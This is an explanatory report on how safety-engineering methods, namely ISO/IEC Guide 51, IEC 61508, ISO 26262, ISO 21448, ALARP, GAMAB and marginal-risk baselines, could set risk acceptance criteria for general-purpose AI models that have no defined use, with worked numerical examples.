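# Setting risk acceptance criteria for general-purpose AI models without a defined use

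## How safety engineering derives tolerable risk from a use

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, set before an assessment begins, for how much risk of a given kind people will accept and on what basis. For example, aviation authorities cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, and nuclear regulators cap the yearly risk of death from a plant. In both cases the regulator knows what the machine is for, and can find out who will be near it, how often, and what happens to them if it fails.

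Those facts are missing for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which its developer, the organisation that trains it, releases without one intended use. The same model may write advertisements, repair software and answer a nurse's question about a dose. Deployers, the organisations that build the model into a product or put it to a particular purpose, decide its uses later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the aviation and nuclear limits with current practice for AI, where developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. These are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt, and they stand in for a level of risk. Whether these thresholds can replace an ordinary risk criterion depends on what goes into one.

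### Hazard, harm and tolerable risk

The basic vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. Harm means injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. In an example from *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a washing machine's spinning drum is a hazard, opening the door while it turns is the hazardous event, and the result may be a wet floor or crushed fingers. Severity is how bad the harm is, and risk combines severity with the likelihood of the harm.

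Under Guide 51, the likelihood of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. An engineer can use a test bench to measure how often a washing machine's door lock fails, but not how many households have a toddler within reach of the door.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, by the current values of their society, and treats "acceptable risk" as a synonym. A product is safe when its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is tolerable. Whether a product is safe therefore depends on the context, so the Guide's procedure starts with the use. The assessor identifies the likely users, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and only then looks for hazards, estimates their risk and reduces any risk that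 is not tolerable. The Guide adds that the same machine may need different safeguards in a workplace and a home, because an employer can train workers and make them wear protective equipment, which may not happen in a home.

### From a setting to an integrity level

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering concerned with systems whose failure could cause harm. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which ISO 26262 adapts for road vehicles. Both standards turn a tolerable risk into an engineering requirement by defining the system and its setting, finding and rating the hazards, stating what the safeguards must achieve, and assigning a level of rigour to match.

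Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, applies the standard to a busy road that pedestrians need to cross. The analyst first identifies the "equipment under control", meaning the hazardous thing before anyone adds a safeguard. Here Fowler chooses the flow of traffic. The analyst then needs to know the mix of vehicles and their numbers at different hours, the width of the road, the speed limit, any schools or hospitals nearby, and the age and mobility of the pedestrians. The main hazard is that vehicles and pedestrians will try to occupy the same piece of road at the same time. The safety function is therefore to keep them apart in time or space, which a signal-controlled crossing or a footbridge could do. Fowler observes that where traffic and pedestrians are sparse, drivers' ordinary care would probably make the risk tolerable without a crossing.

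The reliability that a safeguard needs comes out of a ratio. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once in 5 years, and the acceptance criterion allows this once in 10,000 years. The safeguards must cut the frequency by a factor of

(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000.

A single protective function that does all of this may fail on no more than 1 demand in 2,000. IEC 61508 sorts such probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a factor of ten wide, and this one falls in SIL 3 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000). The level determines how strict the rules are for hardware, software and working procedures. Two independent safeguards could also meet the same target together, with one failing on 1 demand in 100 and the other on 1 in 20. The figure of 10,000 years has to come from elsewhere, for instance ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"),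 under which operators reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

If the plant changes, the ratio changes, even if the valves and sensors stay the same. Fowler quotes a note in IEC 61508 that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component", but it does belong to a function in a setting. Fowler also concludes that an analysis of how often a safeguard fails cannot show by itself that the risk is tolerable, because the analyst must also know how much risk the safeguard had to remove.

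ISO 26262 also derives tolerable risk from a use, but with scales instead of frequencies. The analysis starts with the "item", the vehicle system under analysis. Its definition must cover the functional concept, the system boundaries, the operational environment, legal requirements and dependencies on other items, according to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). Analysts list the item's malfunctions, place each in the driving situations where it could do damage, and rate every such combination. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the rating as a sum of three scores. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently), and controllability up to C3, the hardest to control. If none of the three is zero, the analyst adds them. A total of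 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals are rated "QM", for quality management. Analysts then write a safety goal for every hazardous event not rated QM, according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020). Each goal takes the level of its event. If analysts merge similar goals, the merged goal takes the highest level among them, under a clause quoted in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020).

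Two of the three ratings, exposure and controllability, describe a use. Exposure is being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), using the standard's wording, describes controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved". Suppose an electronic fault could kill (S3). If the car is in the dangerous situation very frequently (E4) and the driver can hardly correct the fault (C3), the ratings total 10, which is level D. If the same unit with the same fault is in a vehicle that seldom meets the situation (E2) and whose driver can usually steer out of it (C2), the total is 7, which is level A.

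The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) applied the full procedure to a generic lane-centring system in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018). It derived 153 possible malfunctions from 24 functions and found that 113 of them led to at least one of five vehicle-level hazards. It then built 48 driving scenarios from speed, road type, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. NHTSA cautions that the same hazard can receive different levels in different scenarios and systems. For example, unintended sideways motion may rate lower as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because analysts of the brakes assume that the driver can still steer. A potentially fatal hazard can be rated QM if people rarely encounter it or can easily control it.

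The method has critics in its own industry. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) calls the definition of an operational situation vague for vehicles without a human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that ISO 26262 lets manufacturers clear hazards one at a time without explicitly requiring them to add up the risk of the whole vehicle. Neither criticism disputes that risk must be assessed for a particular setting. Koopman and Widen want a stronger link to the setting, because they say a driverless car must also keep itself within the conditions for which its makers claim safety, a job that older standards left to human judgment.

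### The inputs missing at release

The same steps are hard to apply to a general-purpose model on the day of its release. The model's own boundary is clear enough, but the item in the sense of ISO 26262 is the product around it, which may not exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list the dependencies of such systems or to settle who is responsible at the interfaces between them. Guide 51 starts with identifying the likely users, who could be almost anyone. Hazards are also hard to identify, because a wrong answer is a potential source of harm only where somebody might rely on it. That leaves no defined hazard for which to rate exposure, controllability and severity.

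Wrong answers pose a further problem because they are seldom malfunctions. A model that recommends the wrong dose is usually working as built, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 on the concept phase, does not cover such nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers it under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). But ISO 21448 keeps the ISO 26262 definitions of risk and safety, as Koopman and Widen point out, so applying it still requires a defined use.

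A formula shows which quantities are missing. The yearly risk R from a model is the sum, over all its uses u, of four factors:

R = Σ N(u) × p(u) × c(u) × S(u)

Here N is the number of requests a year, p the chance of a wrong answer, c the chance that a wrong answer causes harm despite any checks in place, and S the severity of that harm. The factors correspond roughly to the elements of risk in Guide 51, with N for exposure, p for the hazardous event and c for the failure to avoid harm. A developer can estimate p before release by testing, if the test questions resemble those users will ask. The other three depend on who adopts the model and what they build around it.

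Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 requests, whatever the use. Severity is measured in injuries, and each harmful error causes one.

| Use | Requests a day | Wrong answers a day | Share of wrong answers that injure someone | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | none | 0 |
| Medicine-dosing assistant, no check | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | about 36 |
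| Medicine-dosing assistant, pharmacist catches 95% of errors | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | about 1.8 |

The marketing tool makes a hundred times as many mistakes as the dosing assistant and hurts nobody. The pharmacist removes 95% of the injuries without any change to the model. (That figure is generous. At this error rate the pharmacist would see one wrong answer in every 10,000, and people are not good at staying alert for something so rare.)

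A risk acceptance criterion is meant to let a developer work backwards from tolerable harm to a tolerable error rate. Suppose a health authority will tolerate one injury a year from the dosing service. The model may then be wrong at most once in 365,000 answers if nobody checks them, or once in about 18,000 if the pharmacist does. If the model writes marketing copy, a limit on injuries doesn't limit its error rate. All three results are correct for the same model, so its developer has no single error rate to aim for. A measured error rate can show that a risk is tolerable only if someone knows how much harm each error does, which is another form of Fowler's point about safeguards.

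### How far the missing context blocks the derivation

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that evaluating the risk and safety of general models has become "intractable" because they have no defined operating envelope, which leaves too many applications and so too many risks. She compares this with type certification in aviation, where the authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle across all domains. Khlaaf thinks it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first solve the problem for every conceivable task. She proposes that they assess each intended use separately, within a written operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which the system should work properly.

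"Intractable" is a stronger claim than the formula supports. In the example, dosing accounts for about 1% of the traffic and all of the injuries, so a developer who could identify the few dangerous uses in advance might safely ignore most of the sum. When a product has no stated purpose, Guide 51 defines its intended use as the generally understood pattern of usage, which a developer can partly observe if it runs the model on its own servers. But the developer observes mostly N, and only after release. It would have to learn from the hospital whether a pharmacist checks the answer before it affects the patient. Khlaaf's claim looks right for calculating total risk before release, but weaker for a particular severe harm that a developer singles out and studies.

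Manufacturers sell industrial controllers to many sectors, and independent companies certify them against IEC 61508 before anyone has chosen a plant. Lundteigen describes one such controller, made by ABB. This is a precedent for certifying a language model without a defined use. One reason it may not carry over is that the controller's certificate settles less than it seems to. The plant's owner must still ensure that the hazard analysis is done, and engineers must follow a safety manual that restricts how they program the controller. The certifier also has a specification to check the controller against. Khlaaf argues that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it will learn, and she doubts that engineers can quantify its failures as they do for conventional control systems. If she is right, even p is less certain than the table assumes.

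The standard reflects that doubt. Lundteigen (July 2026) reads the current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, as not permitting AI. Sovrano and Masetti, in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), read it as advising only against AI at SIL 2 and above. They expected a revised or replacement standard by 2024, but the 2010 edition is still in force. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, which describes ways to use AI in safety functions, and they are now developing it into a formal standard.

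## Choosing the principle behind the limit

Regulators have several principles for choosing a tolerable level of risk, such as the pressure tank's limit of one overpressure in 10,000 years. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2001, describes three. A regulator can set a limit that nobody's risk may exceed, because everyone has a right to some protection. It can weigh the cost of each safety measure against the harm the measure prevents. Or it can require state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. Transport engineers also require a new system to be no more dangerous than what already exists. AI developers have adopted a looser version of this requirement under the name "marginal risk".

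### Absolute limits and their units

The best-known absolute limit comes from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour (cited in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that limit would have such a failure about once in 20 years.

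In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues give these figures per plant-year, whereas the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives them as the risk to an individual person per year. If two plants are near the same town, a resident could face a total risk of up to 2 in 10,000 under a per-plant limit, but under a per-person limit the combined risk from both plants can't exceed 1 in 10,000.

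The unit of exposure is hard to choose for a general-purpose model. Regulators of driverless cars can count crashes per million miles, but *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) finds that almost every other area of AI lacks an agreed measure of exposure. In healthcare, Santoro considers counting every model output, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries would give very different rates depending on which is counted.

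Another problem with a limit per request is that harmless traffic lowers the rate of harm. The unchecked dosing assistant in the earlier example injured about 36 people a year in 36.5 million requests, or one per million. If the developer divides the same injuries by all the model's traffic, including the marketing copy, the rate falls to about one per 100 million. Under a limit of one injury per 10 million requests, the assistant would fail but the model would pass. The developer could also lower the model's rate by finding more marketing customers, without preventing any injuries.

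A limit per user would miss many of the people at risk. A nurse may ask the model about a medicine that a patient then takes, and the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model. To state the risk per exposed person, as HSE does, a developer would have to know how many patients each deployer serves.

A yearly limit on large accidents seems closer to what a developer needs for catastrophic risks. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year for a single major industrial activity. But HSE based this limit on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable around one group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different hazards. The limit also depends on what counts as a single activity. For a chemical site, HSE counts the units that one company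 controls in one location. A developer would have to decide whether to count one model, all its models, or every copy that other people run after it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

A limit per release suits a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights, but the total risk grows with the number of releases. If each release is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the industry makes 100 releases a year, the yearly chance can be as high as about 1 in 100.

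HSE sets some limits without knowing the workplace. Its occupational exposure limits cap the concentration of a substance in the air, using dose as a surrogate for risk. Scientists look for a dose with no observed harm, then apply a safety factor to allow for uncertainties such as reliance on animal data. This works even though they can rarely calculate the probability of illness. Capability thresholds are a similar surrogate, but the analogy is weak because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who acts on it, whereas inhaling a solvent for eight hours has much the same effect on the body in any factory. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for each component of an AI system, but it estimates risk continually from the system's interaction with its environment, so it needs a running system.

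### ALARP and gross disproportion

Operators also need a rule for risks below the absolute limit, and in the UK that rule is ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may decline a measure only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Edwards was a personal-injury claim, as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out, and it predates the 1974 Act under which HSE now applies the test. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the presumption is that the operator will adopt the measure, so a measure can be compulsory even if the sacrifice outweighs the benefit.

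ALARP applies within a framework that sorts risks into three regions, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. For workers, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable, with rare exceptions. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups, and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, well below the limit for workers.

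A plant gives a simple example. Suppose an explosion would kill 10 workers and would happen once in 2,000 years. Each worker's risk is then at most 1 in 2,000 a year, within the tolerable region, so the operator has to consider further measures. A new shutdown system would cut the frequency to once in 20,000 years and so prevent

10 × (1/2,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.0045 deaths a year,

or 0.09 deaths over a working life of 20 years. HSE's benchmark for the value of preventing a death was about £1 million in 2001, which makes the benefit £90,000. Under the test in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline-industry summary of HSE's views, a measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". The factor starts at 1 and depends on the size of the risk, among other things. With a factor of 3, chosen here for illustration, the operator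 must install the system at any price up to £270,000. A £200,000 system is compulsory, although it costs more than twice the benefit, and a £500,000 system is not.

Suppose a developer could spend £2 million a year on a filter that stops half of a model's wrong answers about medicine doses, and that each prevented injury is worth £100,000.

| What deployers do with the model | Injuries a year without the filter | Injuries prevented a year | Benefit a year | Cost ÷ benefit |
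|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing assistant, no check | about 36 | about 18 | £1.8 million | 1.1 |
| Dosing assistant, pharmacist catches 95% of errors | about 1.8 | about 0.9 | £91,000 | 22 |
| Marketing copy only | 0 | 0 | £0 | no limit |

With the same factor of 3, the filter is compulsory in the first case and grossly disproportionate in the other two. The developer knows what the filter costs and can test how many errors it stops, but only the deployer knows whether there is a pharmacist. HSE tells operators to repeat the calculation with different assumptions if they are unsure how often an accident would happen or how many people it would kill. It stresses this most for operators who want to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. For the filter, the reasonable assumptions cover every case in the table, so repeating the calculation does not settle whether the filter is required.

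### Measures whose cost the developer knows

The burden of proof suggests a reply. Under Edwards it is the owner who must show gross disproportion, so a developer that doesn't know the benefit of a measure cannot refuse it on that ground. The developer can also turn the calculation around and ask how many injuries the filter would have to prevent to be compulsory:

£2,000,000 ÷ (3 × £100,000) ≈ 7 a year.

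It then only needs to know whether seven is plausible. A filter that costs £5,000 a year would have to prevent one injury in 60 years, which is very likely if the model answers thousands of medical questions a day. The reply therefore works for cheap measures. It also fits HSE's practice, since most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors compare the operator's controls with recognised good practice. For a new technology with no recognised good practice of its own, they expect operators to follow whatever good practice does apply and then consider what more they could do.

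Expensive measures are harder to judge, partly because the developer doesn't know their full cost. A filter that stops wrong answers will also stop some right ones, and a nurse who needed one of those is delayed, or worse. HSE counts lost convenience and choice as costs, and for a model these depend on how it is used as much as the benefits do. Putting the burden of proof on the developer can't make up for this missing information. A developer that had to adopt every measure whose benefit it could not estimate would end up not releasing the model, and HSE rejects the idea that ALARP requires every conceivable control.

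ALARP also has no upper limit. A developer that has adopted every cheap measure has shown that further reductions are expensive, but not that the remaining risk is outside the unacceptable region. To show that, it needs an absolute limit and the facts about exposure required to apply it. A developer can therefore use ALARP to decide which safeguards to add, but can't justify a release with ALARP alone.

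Requiring state-of-the-art controls would avoid most questions about use, since a developer can compare its safeguards with the best available ones. HSE objects that the rule ignores costs. Applied literally, it would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories. A developer could also meet the rule without learning how much risk was left, because even the best available safeguard may be poor.

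### Comparing with what already exists

European transport regulators use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art (cited in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). A railway that replaces its signals can compare the new ones with the accident record of the old ones, on the same line and with similar trains. It doesn't have to decide how many deaths would be tolerable in general.

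Deployers can do the same when an AI system takes over a known task. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) start from the requirement that such a system improve on the existing process without adding risk. They observe that the correct answers needed to judge either one are often unavailable, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to collect or can never be known. A hospital could still run the dosing assistant beside its present procedure and investigate the cases where they disagree.

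A general-purpose model has no single predecessor. It replaces a copywriter in one office, a textbook in another and nothing in a third. The word "globally" is also a problem. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related rule that accepts an increase in one risk if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. On a railway, mostly the same passengers are affected by the increase and the reduction. A model that caused more dosing errors and fewer software faults might leave total risk unchanged, but the injured patients would gain little from the better software.

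Positive risk balance requires that a system prevent more harm than it causes. An automated car can meet this requirement by crashing less often than human drivers do, even if it sometimes crashes where a human would not. That comparison needs crash rates for both on similar roads. For a general-purpose model, the developer would have to find a baseline comparable to the human driver for every use.

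Minimum endogenous mortality allows a new technical system to add only a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group, which is that of older children. If that rate is 2 in 10,000 a year and the system may add a twentieth of it, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Although this limit is derived from a comparison, it is absolute, so exposure data is needed here too. The fraction is also based on the assumption that people encounter a limited number of such systems, so somebody would have to decide whether a model counts once or once for every product built on it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* reports that ISO 21448 accepts all three principles, as well as ALARP, as a basis for acceptance criteria.

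### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. It is attractive for a general-purpose model because a developer can sometimes show that total risk hasn't risen without knowing how many requests there are, how often an error causes harm, or how severe the harm is. If a new model replaces an old one in exactly the same uses, only the error rate changes in the earlier formula for yearly risk. Total risk therefore can't rise if that rate is no higher in any use.

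But as models improve, people ask them more questions, on more serious matters, and check fewer answers. If the new model halves the dosing assistant's error rate and the hospital then drops the pharmacist's check, injuries rise from about 1.8 a year to about 18.

For deliberate misuse, the usual comparison is between what an attacker could do with the model and without it. The result depends heavily on which baseline represents "without it". Williams and colleagues list four: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to two. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.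 They found that developers were inconsistent in their policies about which one they meant. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline, first estimating the risk of each scenario without language models, largely from historical rates. It notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

There is a good case for basing the limit on marginal risk in general. Williams and colleagues consider absolute risk harder to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and they call the marginal approach sensible for most purposes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for using this approach with models whose weights anyone can download, since such a model adds little risk if it only offers what is already cheap and accessible. It also cautions that a comparison on release day is not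 enough, because users can later remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

Competitors' models are the disputed baseline. The argument for using them is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if an attacker can use a less protected one. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's version was the most cautious. The company could lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but it would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

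Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the attacker knows about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both together, and that these conditions often fail. The reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because they increase with the number of users. If a rival's model already gives some patients wrong doses, a second model with the same flaw gives wrong doses to more patients. A developer also has to judge the abilities and safeguards of a model it doesn't control, when it can barely measure those of its own.

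The more serious objection is that a moving baseline can hide a rising total. Suppose every new model may add 5% to the risk from the models already available. Each release passes, yet after 20 releases the risk is

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7

times what it was. Against a fixed baseline with a total allowance of 20%, the fourth release would have failed. Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, in which every model looks safe by comparison while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects exponential growth in risk if developers use existing models as the baseline, and rejects comparisons between one open-weight release and the last. Williams and colleagues add a faster route, in which one careless company sets the standard and the others drop to it at once.

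GAMAB permits no increase in risk and compares systems with the state of the art, so the standard tightens as systems improve. A marginal risk test with a competitor baseline allows some increase, and the comparison may be with the least careful firm. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival has killed more passengers.

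A fixed baseline can block a model without making anyone safer. Suppose a freely downloadable model already gives attackers a dangerous ability. A second model with the same ability would fail a test against a 2023 baseline, even if blocking it protected nobody. A moving baseline measures the effect of a single release, while a fixed one measures how much danger has built up since a given date. A developer may reasonably use the moving baseline when choosing safeguards. It is too weak on its own as an acceptance criterion, because the limit then depends on what other companies do, and nobody is responsible for the total risk. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats fixed historical standards and marginal risk as two approaches that developers choose between. Outsiders can seldom check the result. *Evaluating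 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that others could verify.

### Weighing benefits against harms

A developer can also apply cost-benefit analysis to the release itself. It adds up the model's expected benefits, subtracts the expected harms and releases the model if the result is positive. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta assesses benefits alongside risks, and that Anthropic weighs both when it defines its deployment standards.

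Cost-benefit analysis works best where the probabilities are known. Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the harm would come about. Suppose a release would bring £1 billion of benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing £1 trillion. The release would break even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000. If experts' estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected result runs from a loss of £9 billion to a gain of £990 million. More careful accounting of the benefits would hardly narrow that range. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends consistent, evidence-based values for preventing deaths, which helps to estimate the size of the harm but not its probability.

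A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, or reflect what the public cares about. HSE gives the example of licences for adventure activities, which the government introduced after four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historical death rate was low. Ziosi and colleagues point to robust decision making, a technique from climate planning, as one alternative. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that performs acceptably in most of them. A developer could compare a restricted release with an open one this way, without settling on a single probability. It would still have to decide which futures to include and what counts as acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues also regard such techniques as largely untested for advanced AI.

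HSE's own response to uncertainty is to ask for stricter measures as it grows, particularly where the harm may be irreversible. That gives a developer a direction but no number. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the number, since it involves trading one group's benefits against another's risks. A regulator would still need facts about use, and a developer can supply only some of them:

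| Principle | Facts the assessor needs | Can the developer supply them alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | A unit of exposure, the number of people exposed, and the chance and severity of harm | No; deployers hold most of the exposure data |
| ALARP | The cost of each measure, the harm it would prevent, and evidence that the risk is below the upper limit | Enough for cheap measures; not for costly ones or for the upper limit |
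| State-of-the-art controls | The best safeguards available | Largely, but they don't reveal the remaining risk |
| GAMAB | The system being replaced and its safety record | No; a deployer can, for a known task |
| Positive risk balance | Harm prevented and harm caused in each use | No |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | The natural death rate, the exposure of each person, and the number of systems that share the allowance | Only the death rate, which is public |
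| Marginal risk, pre-AI baseline | What people could do without AI, and what they would do with the model | Partly, for a specific misuse scenario |
| Marginal risk, competitor baseline | Rivals' abilities and safeguards, and how users would switch | Partly for open-weight rivals, which it can test; rarely for closed ones |
| Cost-benefit weighing | All significant benefits and harms, with their probabilities | No |

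## From acceptable harm to a test target: the SOTIF method

A limit on harm is of little use unless someone can show that a system meets it. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), gives carmakers a method for doing this (ISO, 2022). The method starts with a tolerable rate of harm and derives from it an amount of testing. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

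### Harm with nothing broken

Suppose a car's automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. Every part works and the software runs as written, but the driver behind may not stop in time. ISO 26262 doesn't help here, because it assumes the intended function is safe. ISO names three typical causes of such behaviour, which it says matter particularly for machine learning: a system perceives its surroundings wrongly, handles varied inputs badly, or makes decisions that people do not expect.

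ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. This may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that the designers left out, or a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. A triggering condition is a circumstance in which the weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. For the brake, the weakness is poor recognition and the triggering condition is the sign. A language model that answers questions about medicine doses might convert units poorly, and a question that gives the patient's weight in pounds would be the triggering condition.

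The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The size of an area reflects only the number of scenarios in it, so one unknown scenario that occurs every day can matter more than a thousand that almost never occur. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but has no metric for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

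### The procedure for an emergency brake

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the procedure for an emergency brake. Analysts first identify the hazardous behaviour, here braking for no reason. They could drop it if its consequences were harmless or generally controllable, but the rear-end collisions it can cause are neither. They then choose a rationale for the limit. The standard's example doesn't name one, but Betschinske and colleagues read it as applying positive risk balance, which requires that the brake not cause more rear-end collisions than it could prevent.

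Engineers use traffic statistics to turn this into an acceptance criterion. If drivers in a country cover 1 trillion km a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions (illustrative figures), they have one collision per 5 million km. The brake may then activate unnecessarily at most once per 5 million km. This limit is cautious because most unnecessary braking does not cause a collision. Engineers can tighten it further with a safety factor.

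The engineers then set a validation target, which is how much testing they must complete, and with how many failures at most, to show that the criterion is met. A target might be 15 million km of driving without any unnecessary braking. The engineers run the test, review the results alongside their other evidence, and recommend for or against release. After release, they must monitor the cars to check that their estimate of the residual risk was right.

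### From a rate of harm to a rate of errors

Harm is usually too rare to test for directly, so an annex to the standard converts the tolerable rate of harm, A, into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, R:

R = A ÷ (P(E) × P(C) × P(S))

P(E) is the chance that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone, for example with another car close behind. P(C) is the chance that nobody avoids the harm, and P(S) is the chance that the harm is severe enough to count.

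The same formula gives the earlier limit of about 1 wrong answer in 18,000 for the dosing assistant with a pharmacist. The pharmacist's 1 in 20 chance of missing an error is P(C), and the 1 in 100 chance that an unchecked error injures someone combines P(E) and P(S).

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* finds three faults in the annex's calculation. One is that it doesn't make each probability depend on everything before it, as it should. For example, a pharmacist may catch nearly every tenfold overdose but miss many small ones. The errors that reach patients are then milder than the average error, so multiplying average probabilities would give the wrong answer.

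The calculation also treats one hazardous behaviour as the only cause of the harm. In the paper's example, ice falls from a truck and injures people in an automated car behind it. This could happen because the car followed too closely or swerved badly. The two behaviours together must stay within the tolerable rate of harm, so each gets a stricter limit. A dosing assistant can likewise cause harm by recommending the wrong dose, naming the wrong drug or leaving out a warning.

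The most serious fault for a language model is the assumption that the probabilities are known from field data and don't depend on the system. A car that prefers motorways will meet more trucks. A model that writes more confidently may get less checking from nurses, which changes P(C) even if its error rate stays the same. The paper proposes a sum over every combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

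P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B, T) × P(H given E, B, T)

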